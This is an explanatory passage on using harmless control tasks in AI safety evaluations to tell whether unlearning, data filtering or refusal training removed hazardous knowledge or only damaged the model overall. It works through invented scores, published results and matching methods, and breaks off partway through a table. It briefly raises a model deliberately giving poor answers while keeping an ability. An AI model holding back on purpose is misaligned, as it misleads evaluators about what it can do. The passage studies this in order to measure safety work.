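# Control tasks in AI safety evaluation: telling a safety effect from a general change in capability

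## Why a lower score on dangerous tasks is not enough

In AI safety evaluation, a control task is a harmless task that evaluators run alongside a dangerous one to find out whether a safety measure changed only what it was meant to change or the model as a whole. Such measures, or safety interventions, include deleting hazardous documents from the training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, and trying to erase knowledge that it already has. Evaluators usually judge an intervention by the model's score on a sensitive task, meaning one where the intervention should change performance, such as exam questions on dangerous biology. But that score also changes when the model gets worse at everything, when it refuses more, or when someone edits the test. The score on a good control task changes when the model changes in general, but not when an intervention affects only its target.

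### One fall, four explanations

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of hazardous-biology questions correctly before an intervention and 42% afterwards. The intervention may have worked as hoped and removed the knowledge, or it may have made the model worse at everything, including biology. The model may still know the answers but refuse to give them, or deliberately give poor ones. It's also possible that the model has hardly changed and the score fell because somebody reworded the prompt or updated the script that extracts answers from the model's replies.

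Suppose the model is also tested on two harmless tasks, general biology and writing code. General biology is a near control because it has much in common with the dangerous subject, while writing code is a far control because it has little in common with it. Beforehand, the model scored 70% on general biology and 75% on writing code.

| Explanation | Hazardous biology (60% before) | General biology (70% before) | Code (75% before) |
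|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted ability removed | 42% | about 70%, or a little lower | about 75% |
| Whole model damaged | 42% | falls, perhaps to the low 50s | falls, perhaps to the high 50s |
| Model refuses or holds back | 42% | about 70%, lower if refusals spread to harmless biology | about 75% |
| Test or scoring changed | 42% | falls only if it shares the changed prompt or script | falls only if it shares the changed prompt or script |

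The far control mainly detects damage to the whole model. Removing an ability and training the model to refuse produce almost the same scores, and no choice of harmless tasks can reliably distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a serious attempt to elicit the ability from the model. If evaluators think to check for a changed test, they can easily rule it out by running the untreated model on the current version. If that model also scores 42%, the intervention did not lower the score.

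How a test is scored also affects which explanation for a lower score is likely. *EvoMU* (2026), which searches automatically for ways to erase knowledge, takes the answer option the model rates most probable. The model cannot refuse in words under that rule, so outright refusal is an unlikely explanation for a lower score. On tests that grade written replies, both refusal and a change in style can lower the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, while about a fifth required a structured output format. Training that makes a model wordier can lower its score on such tests even if its knowledge is intact. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises a similar concern about switching between multiple-choice and open-ended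 answers, since an intervention's apparent effect may depend on the format.

### The interventions and the scores

Which explanation deserves the most suspicion depends on the intervention. The earliest intervention is pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous text before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text. A filtered model has no earlier, unfiltered version to compare it with, so the evaluator trains a second model on unfiltered text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this at the AI company Anthropic for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave both models in each pair the same number of training examples, so that a shortage of text could not be mistaken for a safety effect.

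Other interventions work on a finished model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and refusal training is fine-tuning on examples of declining. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from the model, usually by fine-tuning it with one set of texts to forget and another to retain. Activation steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a chosen vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. If a score falls after refusal training, the first explanation to consider is that the model still has the ability but declines to use it. Unlearning and steering may also lower the score by damaging the model more generally. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remark that models are not organised internally in a way that would make precise removal easy.

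Most scores in this field are multiple-choice accuracies, which guessing distorts. WMDP, the standard set of questions on hazardous knowledge, offers four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25%. In the invented case, the model fell from 35 points above guessing to 17, a loss of about half, though its raw score fell by less than a third. Chen and colleagues apply the same correction to a difference that looks small in the raw scores. Their filtered model scored 30.8% and their unfiltered model 33.7%. That gap of 2.9 points is a third of the 8.7 points that separated the unfiltered model from guessing, so they report a 33% reduction. With an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, the 33% figure is uncertain by several percentage points.

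On four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that has lost only the dangerous knowledge and a model with badly damaged general abilities will also both score near 25%, because both are guessing.

Measuring loss avoids some of these problems because the model has no options to guess among and no question to refuse. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. Rathi and Radford used it on models too small for exams to show anything. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and measured loss on medical papers, with biology papers as a near control and papers from other sciences and philosophy as a far control. Predicting medical text well is still quite different from answering medical questions, and they also gave their largest models exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable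 drop on harmless subjects, including biology, which is close to the pattern expected if the medical capability had been removed.

### Two results that look alike on the dangerous questions

The results for unlearning are less clear-cut. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) added expert-level "boundary" questions to WMDP that are safe but close in subject to the hazardous ones. They then applied several unlearning methods to two open models. One method, RMU, pushes the model's activations towards random values when it processes hazardous text. These are RMU's results for biology, in per cent correct.

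| Questions | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 65.9 | 31.7 | 69.1 | 25.0 |
| Safe expert biology (boundary) | 98.0 | 47.0 | 100.0 | 26.0 |
| School and college biology | 72.0 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 37.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 58.7 | 57.6 | 60.1 | 40.2 |

Llama looks like the greater success on the hazardous questions alone, because its score fell to the level of guessing, but it also lost twenty points on general knowledge and half its score in school biology. Zephyr kept nearly all its general knowledge, so the far control alone would suggest that the intervention had removed only hazardous knowledge. However, Zephyr lost 51 points on safe expert questions, more than it lost on the hazardous ones. The intervention seems to have removed a range of advanced microbiology knowledge,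 both harmless and dangerous.

The boundary figures need careful interpretation because a language model wrote the questions and no human expert checked the biology set. Zephyr's starting score of 98% on that set also means the questions were much easier for it than the hazardous ones. However, an expert did check the matching cybersecurity set, and Zephyr's score on it fell from 96% to 46%.

Even so, researchers commonly take the hazardous score at face value. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats lower WMDP accuracy as more successful forgetting, and *EvoMU* defines its forgetting score as one minus that accuracy. Both use MMLU to check general ability. MMLU would have shown the damage to Llama but almost none of the damage to Zephyr, because few of its questions cover microbiology or related subjects.

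### Three kinds of control

With a control task, an evaluator tests the same model and intervention on a different task. The evaluator can also keep the dangerous task and change the intervention, in either of two ways.

A placebo intervention is a change of the same kind and strength as the real one, but without the component that is supposed to cause the effect. For unlearning, it might be the same procedure, run for the same number of steps, on cooking texts instead of hazardous ones. If the hazardous-biology score falls just as far, the choice of text mattered little, and any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that call software tools, includes a placebo of this kind. Its permuted-label control shuffles the labels in the data used to derive the steering direction, then pushes the model along the resulting direction, at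 the same layer and by the same distance as in the real intervention.

An ablation tests an intervention with one component removed. *DiffuGuard* (2025) describes a defence for diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over several passes. One component makes the order of filling more random, and another audits finished blocks of text and repairs them. Under one type of attack, 89.8% of attempts succeeded against the undefended model and 59.6% against the full defence. Removing the audit raised the success rate to 90.0%, while removing the randomised order raised it only to 63.1%, so the audit provided nearly all the protection against this attack. Removing the audit made no difference against a different attack, so an ablation's result may not hold beyond the attack tested. An ablation also does not show that the effect is specific to safety, since the responsible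 component may work by making the model less capable in general.

"Control task" has an older meaning in research on the internals of language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations to predict, say, whether a word is a noun. High accuracy might mean that the activations encode grammar, or only that the probe has memorised the vocabulary. So they gave every word a random label and trained the probe on those labels too. A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have reached its grammar score largely by memorising. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later questioned whether success on random labels is always due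 to the probe itself, but the term is still used in its original sense, for instance in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Control tasks of this kind test how much a probe can memorise, so they don't show what an intervention did to a model.

### Subtracting a control and testing with one

The controls used in safety evaluation most closely resemble methods from economics and epidemiology. In the 1850s, the London doctor John Snow compared cholera deaths among customers of two water companies, one of which had moved its intake to a cleaner source. *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (2020) counts this among the earliest natural experiments. Card and Krueger (1994) made the approach famous in economics. According to *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), they measured fast-food employment in New Jersey before and after a rise in the state's minimum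 wage, and compared the change with that in neighbouring Pennsylvania. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated group. Epidemiologists use negative controls, a term that Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised in 2010. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a negative-control outcome must not be caused by the treatment and must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest.

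Difference-in-differences subtracts the control. A negative control, in the use that Lipsitch and his co-authors had in mind, raises an alarm and leaves the estimate alone. Safety evaluators can do either with a harmless task, and the two uses rest on different assumptions. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, write an estimated effect as the true effect plus bias plus chance error, or δ + b + ε. For a placebo task, a control task on which the true effect is known to be zero, only its own bias and error remain, b′ + ε′. Subtracting one from the other gives

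δ + (b − b′) + (ε − ε′),

which equals the true effect on average only if the two biases are equal. If the hazardous-biology score falls by 18 points and the code score by 5, subtraction credits the intervention with 13. That is right if general damage would have cost 5 points on the biology questions as well. If biology is more fragile and the damage there came to 10 points, the intervention deserves credit for 8.

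Using a placebo task as a test requires a weaker assumption than subtracting its change from the main result. Any bias in the main comparison must also show up on the placebo task, but it can differ in size. The test is also less informative, because a 5-point fall on code is a sign that something general has happened but doesn't give the evaluator a corrected figure. The same task can't serve both purposes, since once its change has been used in the subtraction, it is no longer independent evidence that the subtraction was fair.

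*Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that subtracting the control's change also doubles the variance of the estimate, which isn't worth it when the control has barely changed. The post recommends subtracting only part of the control's change, with the fraction estimated from repeated experiments when these are available.

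A placebo task that shows no change is only mildly reassuring. Bots and colleagues list three ways it can mislead: the measurement may be too noisy to show a change, two biases may cancel, or the task may not share the main outcome's bias. They also cite a review of 184 medical studies with negative controls, of which 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias. Evaluators who use MMLU out of habit should likewise explain why it would share the bias of the dangerous task.

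A control task similar enough to the dangerous task to share its bias may also be directly affected by the intervention. Eggers and colleagues discuss a study of American assault-weapon sales and murders in nearby Mexican towns, which used suicides and accidents as placebo outcomes. An increase in suicides could indicate a general rise in disorder, but guns could also affect suicides directly. General biology has the same problem as a control for dangerous biology, because an intervention on dangerous biology can also affect performance on general biology.

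### What each claim needs

To show that an intervention removed an ability, an evaluator needs to compare the change on the sensitive task set with the change on near and far controls, and then try to recover the ability. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that a model can pass every check on its outputs while still containing recoverable traces of the supposedly forgotten material.

A claim that a model behaves more safely is about what it does, so the evaluator needs to test it on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refuses both has become less useful without getting better at telling them apart. The evaluator also needs to check general ability, because a model will stop writing harmful plans if it can no longer write a coherent plan at all. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which compares how misaligned models become under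 different training treatments, tests every model on eight benchmarks, from school mathematics to trivia. Most scores fall in a narrow range, and the paper concludes that "catastrophic degradations" are not an obvious explanation for its results. The check supports little more than that, since a modest loss of ability could still explain a modest difference in behaviour.

When a paper claims that a safety method did not reduce general ability, the control tasks test that claim directly, so no subtraction is needed. *SafeRI* (2026) shows why they cannot be left out. On one model that handles images and text, its own method and a common form of fine-tuning reached safety scores of 88.88 and 88.85. Its method lowered the model's general ability score from 67.85 to 67.64, while fine-tuning lowered it to 44.95. Broad averages like these are only the minimum, because the survey *Machine Unlearning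 for Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly finds that they miss local damage like Zephyr's.

Finding no significant drop on harmless tasks also does not establish that there was no drop. Chen and colleagues report no significant drop on any of their harmless tests at the filtering threshold they chose, but their mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others, which could mask a real loss. To claim that a safety gain did not reduce other capabilities, an evaluator has to say beforehand how large a loss would matter and then measure precisely enough to rule it out. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

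## Choosing control tasks: how close to the dangerous subject

A near control such as general biology shares many skills with the dangerous subject, so it should reveal damage to those skills. But the intervention can also affect the control task itself, which is called spillover. A far control such as code is fairly safe from spillover, but a model can get much worse at science and still write code as well as before.

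### How each choice biases the estimate

Suppose the invented model from earlier, whose hazardous-biology score fell from 60% to 42%, also fell from 70% to 64% on general biology and stayed at 75% on code. The estimated targeted effect is 12 points with general biology as the control and 18 with code, and which estimate is right depends on why the general-biology score fell.

| Why general biology fell by 6 points | True targeted effect | Estimate using general biology | Estimate using code |
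|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover: some harmless questions relied on the removed knowledge | 18 | 12 (too small) | 18 |
| Shared damage: the model got worse at all technical science questions | 12 | 12 | 18 (too large) |

The evaluator sees the same three scores in both cases. Subtracting a near control makes the targeted effect look too small if there is spillover, and subtracting a far one makes it look too large if shared skills are damaged. If nothing else is wrong, the true effect lies between 12 and 18 points. That range also assumes that shared damage lowers scores on both biology tests by the same number of points, which is only plausible if the tests are similar in difficulty and format.

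Adding chemistry exam questions as a control could narrow the range, because they need the same sort of technical reasoning as biology questions but few of the same facts. If chemistry scores also fell by about 6 points, shared damage is the more likely explanation, whereas spillover is more likely if they didn't fall. This is the main reason to use several controls at different distances from the dangerous subject.

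Spillover is a bias only when the evaluator wants to isolate the targeted effect. If the evaluator wants to know how much worse the intervention made the model for harmless users, the 6-point fall in general biology is relevant whatever caused it.

### Both biases in trained models

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured both near and far controls on models of up to about a billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, biology as the near control, and most other MMLU subjects as the far control. Their method removes medical documents from the training text and, once every 50 training steps, updates the model to make it worse at predicting some of those documents. They compared this method with document filtering alone, filtering individual tokens (words or pieces of words), and applying RMU to a model trained on filtered text.

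The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct exam answers in the largest models, compared with an unfiltered model. The last two columns subtract each control's figure from the medical figure, which Glarou and Jaggi do not do.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Medicine minus biology | Medicine minus other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 1.24 |
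| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 2.03 | 2.92 |
| RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 3.56 | 4.53 |
| Suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 3.50 | 3.93 |

Every method made the model noticeably worse at biology and barely affected the other subjects, so the choice of control matters when comparing methods. RMU's targeted effect appears 0.60 larger than suppression's if the evaluator subtracts the change in the other subjects, but only 0.06 larger if the evaluator subtracts the change in biology. The advantage shrinks because RMU damaged biology more than suppression did, and that extra damage could be spillover, shared damage or both.

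A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much damage an evaluator can miss by using only a far control. During training, a program called the optimiser keeps running averages of past updates and uses them to calculate the next one. Glarou and Jaggi compared sharing these averages between ordinary training and suppression with keeping them separate. In a model of 224 million parameters, the loss on general web text rose by 0.09 either way. On biology papers, it rose by 2.02 with separate averages and by a ruinous 54.10 with shared ones, more than twice the rise on medical papers (25.23). An evaluator who looked only at general text would have rated the two versions equally harmless.

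A likely reason is that the general text consisted of unseen documents from the same filtered collection the model was still training on, so ordinary training kept repairing any damage there. Unlearning has a similar problem, since controls that resemble the texts to be retained will understate the damage to the rest of the model.

Control scores can also improve. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. They tested the models on related subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) and on general ones such as history and geography. Removing biology made the model worse at the related subjects but slightly better at the general ones. The team kept the number of training steps the same, so the model trained without biology spent more of its training on everything else.

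When a control score improves, subtracting its change makes the estimated targeted effect larger. If the hazardous score falls by 18 points and the control rises by 2, the estimate becomes 20. That is correct if the extra training would also have raised the hazardous score by 2 points, for example by improving the model's general reasoning. If the model only learned more history, the correct estimate is still 18.

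*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well each model's internal representations could predict which distant parts of a protein touch. For the largest model, precision fell by 2.80 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.60 on non-viral ones. Subtracting the non-viral change from the viral change gives a fall of 3.40 points, about a fifth more than the raw fall. But the ability to predict the sequences of non-viral proteins hardly changed at any model size. Two control tasks can give different results even when they cover the same harmless subject, because they measure different abilities.

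The protein study also offers a useful way to build graded controls. Maiwald and colleagues defined nested groups of viral proteins, from all viruses down to those that infect humans, then pathogens of concern, then influenza A. They trained models with different groups removed and tested each model on proteins from every level. A protein from a virus that infects only bacteria is therefore part of the sensitive task for a model trained without any viral proteins, but a near control for a model that lacks only proteins from human-infecting viruses.

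The intervention can likewise make a control task part of the target. Shilov and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science as well as biology. With that filter, a drop in medicine scores results directly from removing medical articles, so it can't be used to measure general damage.

### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen and colleagues used controls that varied in how close they were to the dangerous subject in their study of filtering weapons material at Anthropic. Their near control was the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, which they chose because an overly aggressive filter was likely to harm performance on them. Their far controls were prose, code, maths and MMLU as a whole. The full MMLU includes the near-control questions, so the two MMLU results are not fully independent.

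A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the team removed those above a threshold. They drew the filtered training set from a larger pool to keep it the same size as the unfiltered set. The filtered model was therefore trained on some harmless documents missing from the unfiltered set, which could slightly raise its control scores.

Before training any models, the team tested six kinds of classifier on labelled documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering MMLU science questions, and a version of the model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful.) A much smaller fine-tuned model scored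 0.94. Running Claude over the whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, so the team compared using the small classifier alone, adding a list of hazardous names, and adding the prompted classifier as a second step.

The two-step filter slightly raised the hazardous score. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones that the prompted classifier handled so well. That would explain why the filter failed to lower the score, but not why the score rose. The rise might come from ordinary variation between training runs or from the extra harmless text. Because the main result was a fall of only 2.9 points, it would be useful to know how far apart two models trained on equally harmless data can score.

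That fall came from the small classifier on its own, and none of the controls fell significantly. If the controls did stay level, it matters little which one an evaluator subtracts. But the effect is so small that a one-point fall in general chemistry and biology would put a third of it in doubt.

The team also used the near control to choose the filter. They compared the three candidates by plotting scores on the hazardous questions against chemistry and biology scores, picked the best, and reported its results on the same questions. Choosing this way favours candidates that look better than they are by chance. The team could have avoided this by choosing the filter on half the questions and reporting results on the other half.

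### Using a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one

Small models learn too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference, so Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training data instead. In their main result, the largest model trained with token filtering had used over 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well, compared with about 30 times for document filtering.

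A model that learned everything badly would also have a large slowdown on medical text, so that slowdown alone does not show that the filter was selective. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same kind of ratio for each of its evaluation datasets, so readers can compare the target with the controls. In Rathi and Radford's exam results, token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no effect on other sciences or on non-science subjects. One would expect this pattern if filtering spilled over a little into subjects close to the target and did no general damage.

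The boundary between the target and the near control is partly a matter of definition. Rathi and Radford based theirs mostly on the topics in the medical exams. They counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine but left out public health, psychiatry and non-medical genetics. If they had counted virology as biology instead, the same filter would have appeared to cause much more spillover.

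They also cleaned the test texts, using a language model to remove medical documents from the biology set and then removing individual medical tokens. The token labels came from the same procedure that labeled the filter's training data. Cleaning reduces the overlap between target and control, but it also removes from the control the borderline passages that the filter is most likely to harm. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a related problem in their own work, where one classifier chose both the training text and some of the test text, so its mistakes could affect both. Exams and papers from outside sources help because their authors drew the boundaries between subjects without reference to the filter.

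The near control is also useful for comparing two interventions without any subtraction. Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of tokens, and compared the resulting models. When token and document filtering reduced performance on medicine equally, token filtering reduced performance on biology less. They attribute this to document filtering also removing non-medical tokens, which made up about half of the tokens in the documents their classifier flagged as medical. Filters for dangerous material can be even less precise. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

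Substitutes like medicine let researchers train many models from scratch, publish everything, and study how spillover changes with the filter, the training method and model size. Experiments on these substitutes can show that a method can remove one subject and leave a neighbouring one mostly intact. They can also reveal a bad control, as Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with shared averages did.

Experiments on harmless subjects cannot show how large the effect would be on a dangerous one. Medicine is common in the training text and fairly easy to recognise, whereas hazardous knowledge is rare and often mixed in with legitimate science. Even biology, at about 4% of the training tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, was probably more common than hazardous material would be, as Shilov and colleagues point out. Rathi and Radford's filtered models fell to around chance on two medical exams, while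 Chen and colleagues' filter removed a third of the above-chance score on hazardous questions. The two studies used different models, filters and tests, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the effect of filtering differs between medicine and weapons, but it does give a reason not to assume that the 7,000-fold figure applies to hazardous knowledge.

Results may also change with model size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but warned that the trend might reverse. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from examples a user supplies. It might also infer hazardous facts from the general science that filtering is meant to preserve and the near control tests. An evaluator who has tested a method on medicine therefore still needs to test it on the dangerous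 subject, with new controls chosen for that subject.

### Side effects that nobody listed

Even a well-graded set of controls only covers abilities that someone thought to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to search for other changes. It works in three steps:

1. Both the original and the modified model answer the same prompts, sorted into groups by topic.
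2. For each group, a third language model reads 20 answers from each and proposes a difference between them, such as "the modified model often leaves sentences unfinished".
3. A fourth model gets that description and a new answer, without knowing who wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each side.

The description passes if it helps the fourth model tell the two apart on new prompts. When many descriptions are tested, some will pass by luck, so the method applies a correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of those that pass. To check the method, the team gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, such as one with an interest in a certain subject. In every run, at least one description identified the hidden persona, even though the team left out the prompts written for that persona.

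They then examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, no proposed difference passed, so an evaluator who used only those prompts would have found nothing. On 50 groups of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, an average of 10 proposed differences passed. The modified model more often left blanks, misstated people's jobs or wrote something vague. These changes were mild, and the scores ranked a random pair of answers from the two models correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

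After the team changed ten facts in a Llama 3 model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model often drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. The usual yes-or-no personality tests had shown almost no change.

The method costs about nine cents per proposed difference, but the choice of prompts limits what it can find. It looks at typical short answers, so it will miss rare failures and anything that appears only in long conversations. A description that passes is useful for telling the models apart, but some of its details may be false. The method also doesn't show that forgetting Harry Potter in particular caused the blanks, since any fine-tuning of similar strength might have caused them.

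The search is therefore best used as a source of new control tasks. After the Harry Potter result, an evaluator might write a fixed test on completing sentences about real people and run it on a freshly treated model. Testing on the answers that led to the discovery would exaggerate the effect, for the same reason that choosing a filter and reporting its results on the same questions does.

### Choosing a set, step by step

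The steps below use hazardous biology as the example, but they apply to any sensitive subject.

1. **Define the target.** Write down which topics the intervention should affect and which it should leave alone, and decide the borderline cases. Ordinary virology is the obvious one here. If the intervention is allowed to remove it, it is part of the target and can't be a control.

2. **Look at what the intervention touches.** Read a sample of the documents that the filter removes or that the unlearning method trains against, and count the harmless ones by subject. If a fifth of them are ordinary microbiology, expect spillover there.

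3. **Pick controls at three or more distances.** Harmless microbiology could be the nearest, followed by general biology, then chemistry or physics, then code and prose. The middle of the range deserves as much care as the ends, since it helps distinguish spillover from shared damage.

4. **Predict each result in advance.** For each control, write down what should happen if the intervention works as intended, and what should happen if it damages the model in general. Drop any task for which the two predictions are the same.

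5. **Keep the controls separate from the intervention.** Don't take them from the texts that an unlearning method tries to preserve, and don't let the filter's own classifier decide which questions count as harmless. Include at least one test from an outside source.

6. **Check that the controls can detect damage.** Run them on a smaller or less fully trained version of the model. If a control scores the same on that version as on the finished model, it probably won't reveal a general loss of ability either.

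7. **Assign the roles before testing the treated model.** Decide which control to subtract and which to keep as an independent check. Use separate questions for choosing the filter's settings and for reporting the result.

8. **Search a trial version for unlisted changes.** Use several kinds of prompt, including some close to the target. Turn whatever passes into fixed tasks, and run them on new prompts in the final evaluation.

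9. **Report every control.** Give the estimate after subtracting the near control and again after subtracting a far one. If the two are far apart, use the middle controls to work out why, and if those don't settle it, report the whole range.

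## Matching the two sets on difficulty, format and precision

A control task on a subject close to the dangerous one can still mislead, because the same loss of ability affects some questions more than others. When a model gets slightly worse at everything, most of the change in its score comes from questions it could only just answer before. It will still get the very easy questions right, and it was already failing the ones far beyond it. If the hazardous questions are mostly ones it could only just answer and the harmless questions are mostly easy, general damage will lower the hazardous score much more than the harmless one, and the intervention will look selective.

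### The same mistake in studies of patients

Psychologists ran into this problem about fifty years ago. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than healthy people on almost every mental task, so researchers looked for tasks on which they did especially badly. After almost ten years of such work, Loren and Jean Chapman were puzzled by the many contradictory findings and came to suspect that some of the results, including their own, only reflected the patients doing worse in general (Chapman and Chapman, *This Week's Citation Classic*, 1984). They showed that a group that is worse at everything falls furthest behind on the tests with the greatest reliability and the widest spread of scores. These tests tend to consist of moderately difficult questions.

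*The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* describes reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested, and discriminating power as a test's ability to spread out people's scores. A test has very little discriminating power if everyone scores close to zero or close to full marks.

In "Problems in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficit" (1973), Chapman and Chapman argued that artefacts confounded most of the several dozen studies of cognitive deficit published each year. They advised researchers to match tasks on reliability, score distribution, and the average and spread of question difficulty, using only healthy people's results. For AI models, this means matching questions using only untreated models' results. If the treated model's answers were also used to judge which questions are equally hard,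 the matching would remove part of the effect that the evaluator wants to measure.

Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, gave the same warning about control tasks in general. A group may fall further behind on the experimental task than on the control task just because the experimental task discriminates better.

When brain damage impairs one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a dissociation. A dissociation doesn't prove that separate systems perform the two tasks, because one task may just be more vulnerable to the damage. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) traces this objection to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who raised it in 1955. Tim Shallice later gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so the pattern is no reason to think the brain has a separate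 system for them. Similarly, a model that keeps its school biology and loses its expert virology may have lost the virology first because it is harder.

### Measuring difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is from the pattern of who answers it correctly. Researchers now apply it to language models by treating each model as a test-taker. In its two-parameter version, the chance P that a model answers a question correctly is

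P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance rises as ability passes that point, and e is the constant 2.718. By convention, the average test-taker has an ability of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. (A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance for guessing, which suits multiple-choice questions.)

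Suppose an intervention lowers a model's ability from 1 to 0 on every subject. On a hazardous question with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.5, the model's chance of answering correctly falls from 67.9% to 32.1%. On an easy harmless question with difficulty −1.5 and the same discrimination, it falls from 97.7% to 90.5%. Subtracting one change from the other would suggest a targeted effect of 29 points, although ability fell equally on every subject. A harmless question with the same difficulty as the hazardous one but a discrimination of 0.5 would not be much better as a control, because the model's chance of answering it correctly falls by only 12 points.

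*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that when judging a question's difficulty, it matters how capable the models that fail it are, as well as what share of models fail. Reading the questions is also a poor substitute for testing them. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) asked 42 models to predict the discrimination of reading-comprehension questions for human students, and their predictions were unreliable.

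Discrimination can differ widely between familiar subjects. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), high-school politics and psychology had some of the highest average discrimination in MMLU, while college mathematics and abstract algebra had some of the lowest. Abstract algebra would therefore reveal little about a general loss of ability if used as a far control, even though it may look demanding. Very hard tests can have a similar weakness. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), 29 models averaged 17% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert problems, so most of their scores could not fall much further.

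### Building matched sets

An evaluator can build the two sets in six steps.

1. Run both pools of questions on untreated models of widely varying strength, such as different sizes from one family and versions saved during training. The weakest should be at least as weak as the treated model might become. Leave out models that refuse the hazardous questions, because refusals make those questions look harder than they are.
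2. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in a single analysis, so that both pools are on the same scale.
3. Drop questions with discrimination near zero. They can't detect damage, and their difficulty estimates are unstable because the calculation divides by a number close to zero.
4. Pair each hazardous question with a harmless one that has similar values, using limits set in advance.
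5. Discard every question without a partner.
6. Test both sets on untreated models that played no part in the earlier steps. The two average scores should rise together as the models get stronger.

The last step matters because the difficulty estimates contain errors. If the harmless pool is easier overall, some of the harmless questions chosen as matches will have seemed hard only by chance, and on new models they will be easier than the questions they were matched with. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) similarly checks its difficulty estimates against the performance of several large language models.

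This invented example has four hazardous questions (H) and six harmless ones (C). The fourth column shows how far the chance of a correct answer falls when ability drops from 1 to 0 on everything. Paired questions may differ by at most 0.2 in either value.

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Fall (points) | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 22.5 | C3 |
| H2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 33.1 | C5 |
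| H3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 23.6 | C6 |
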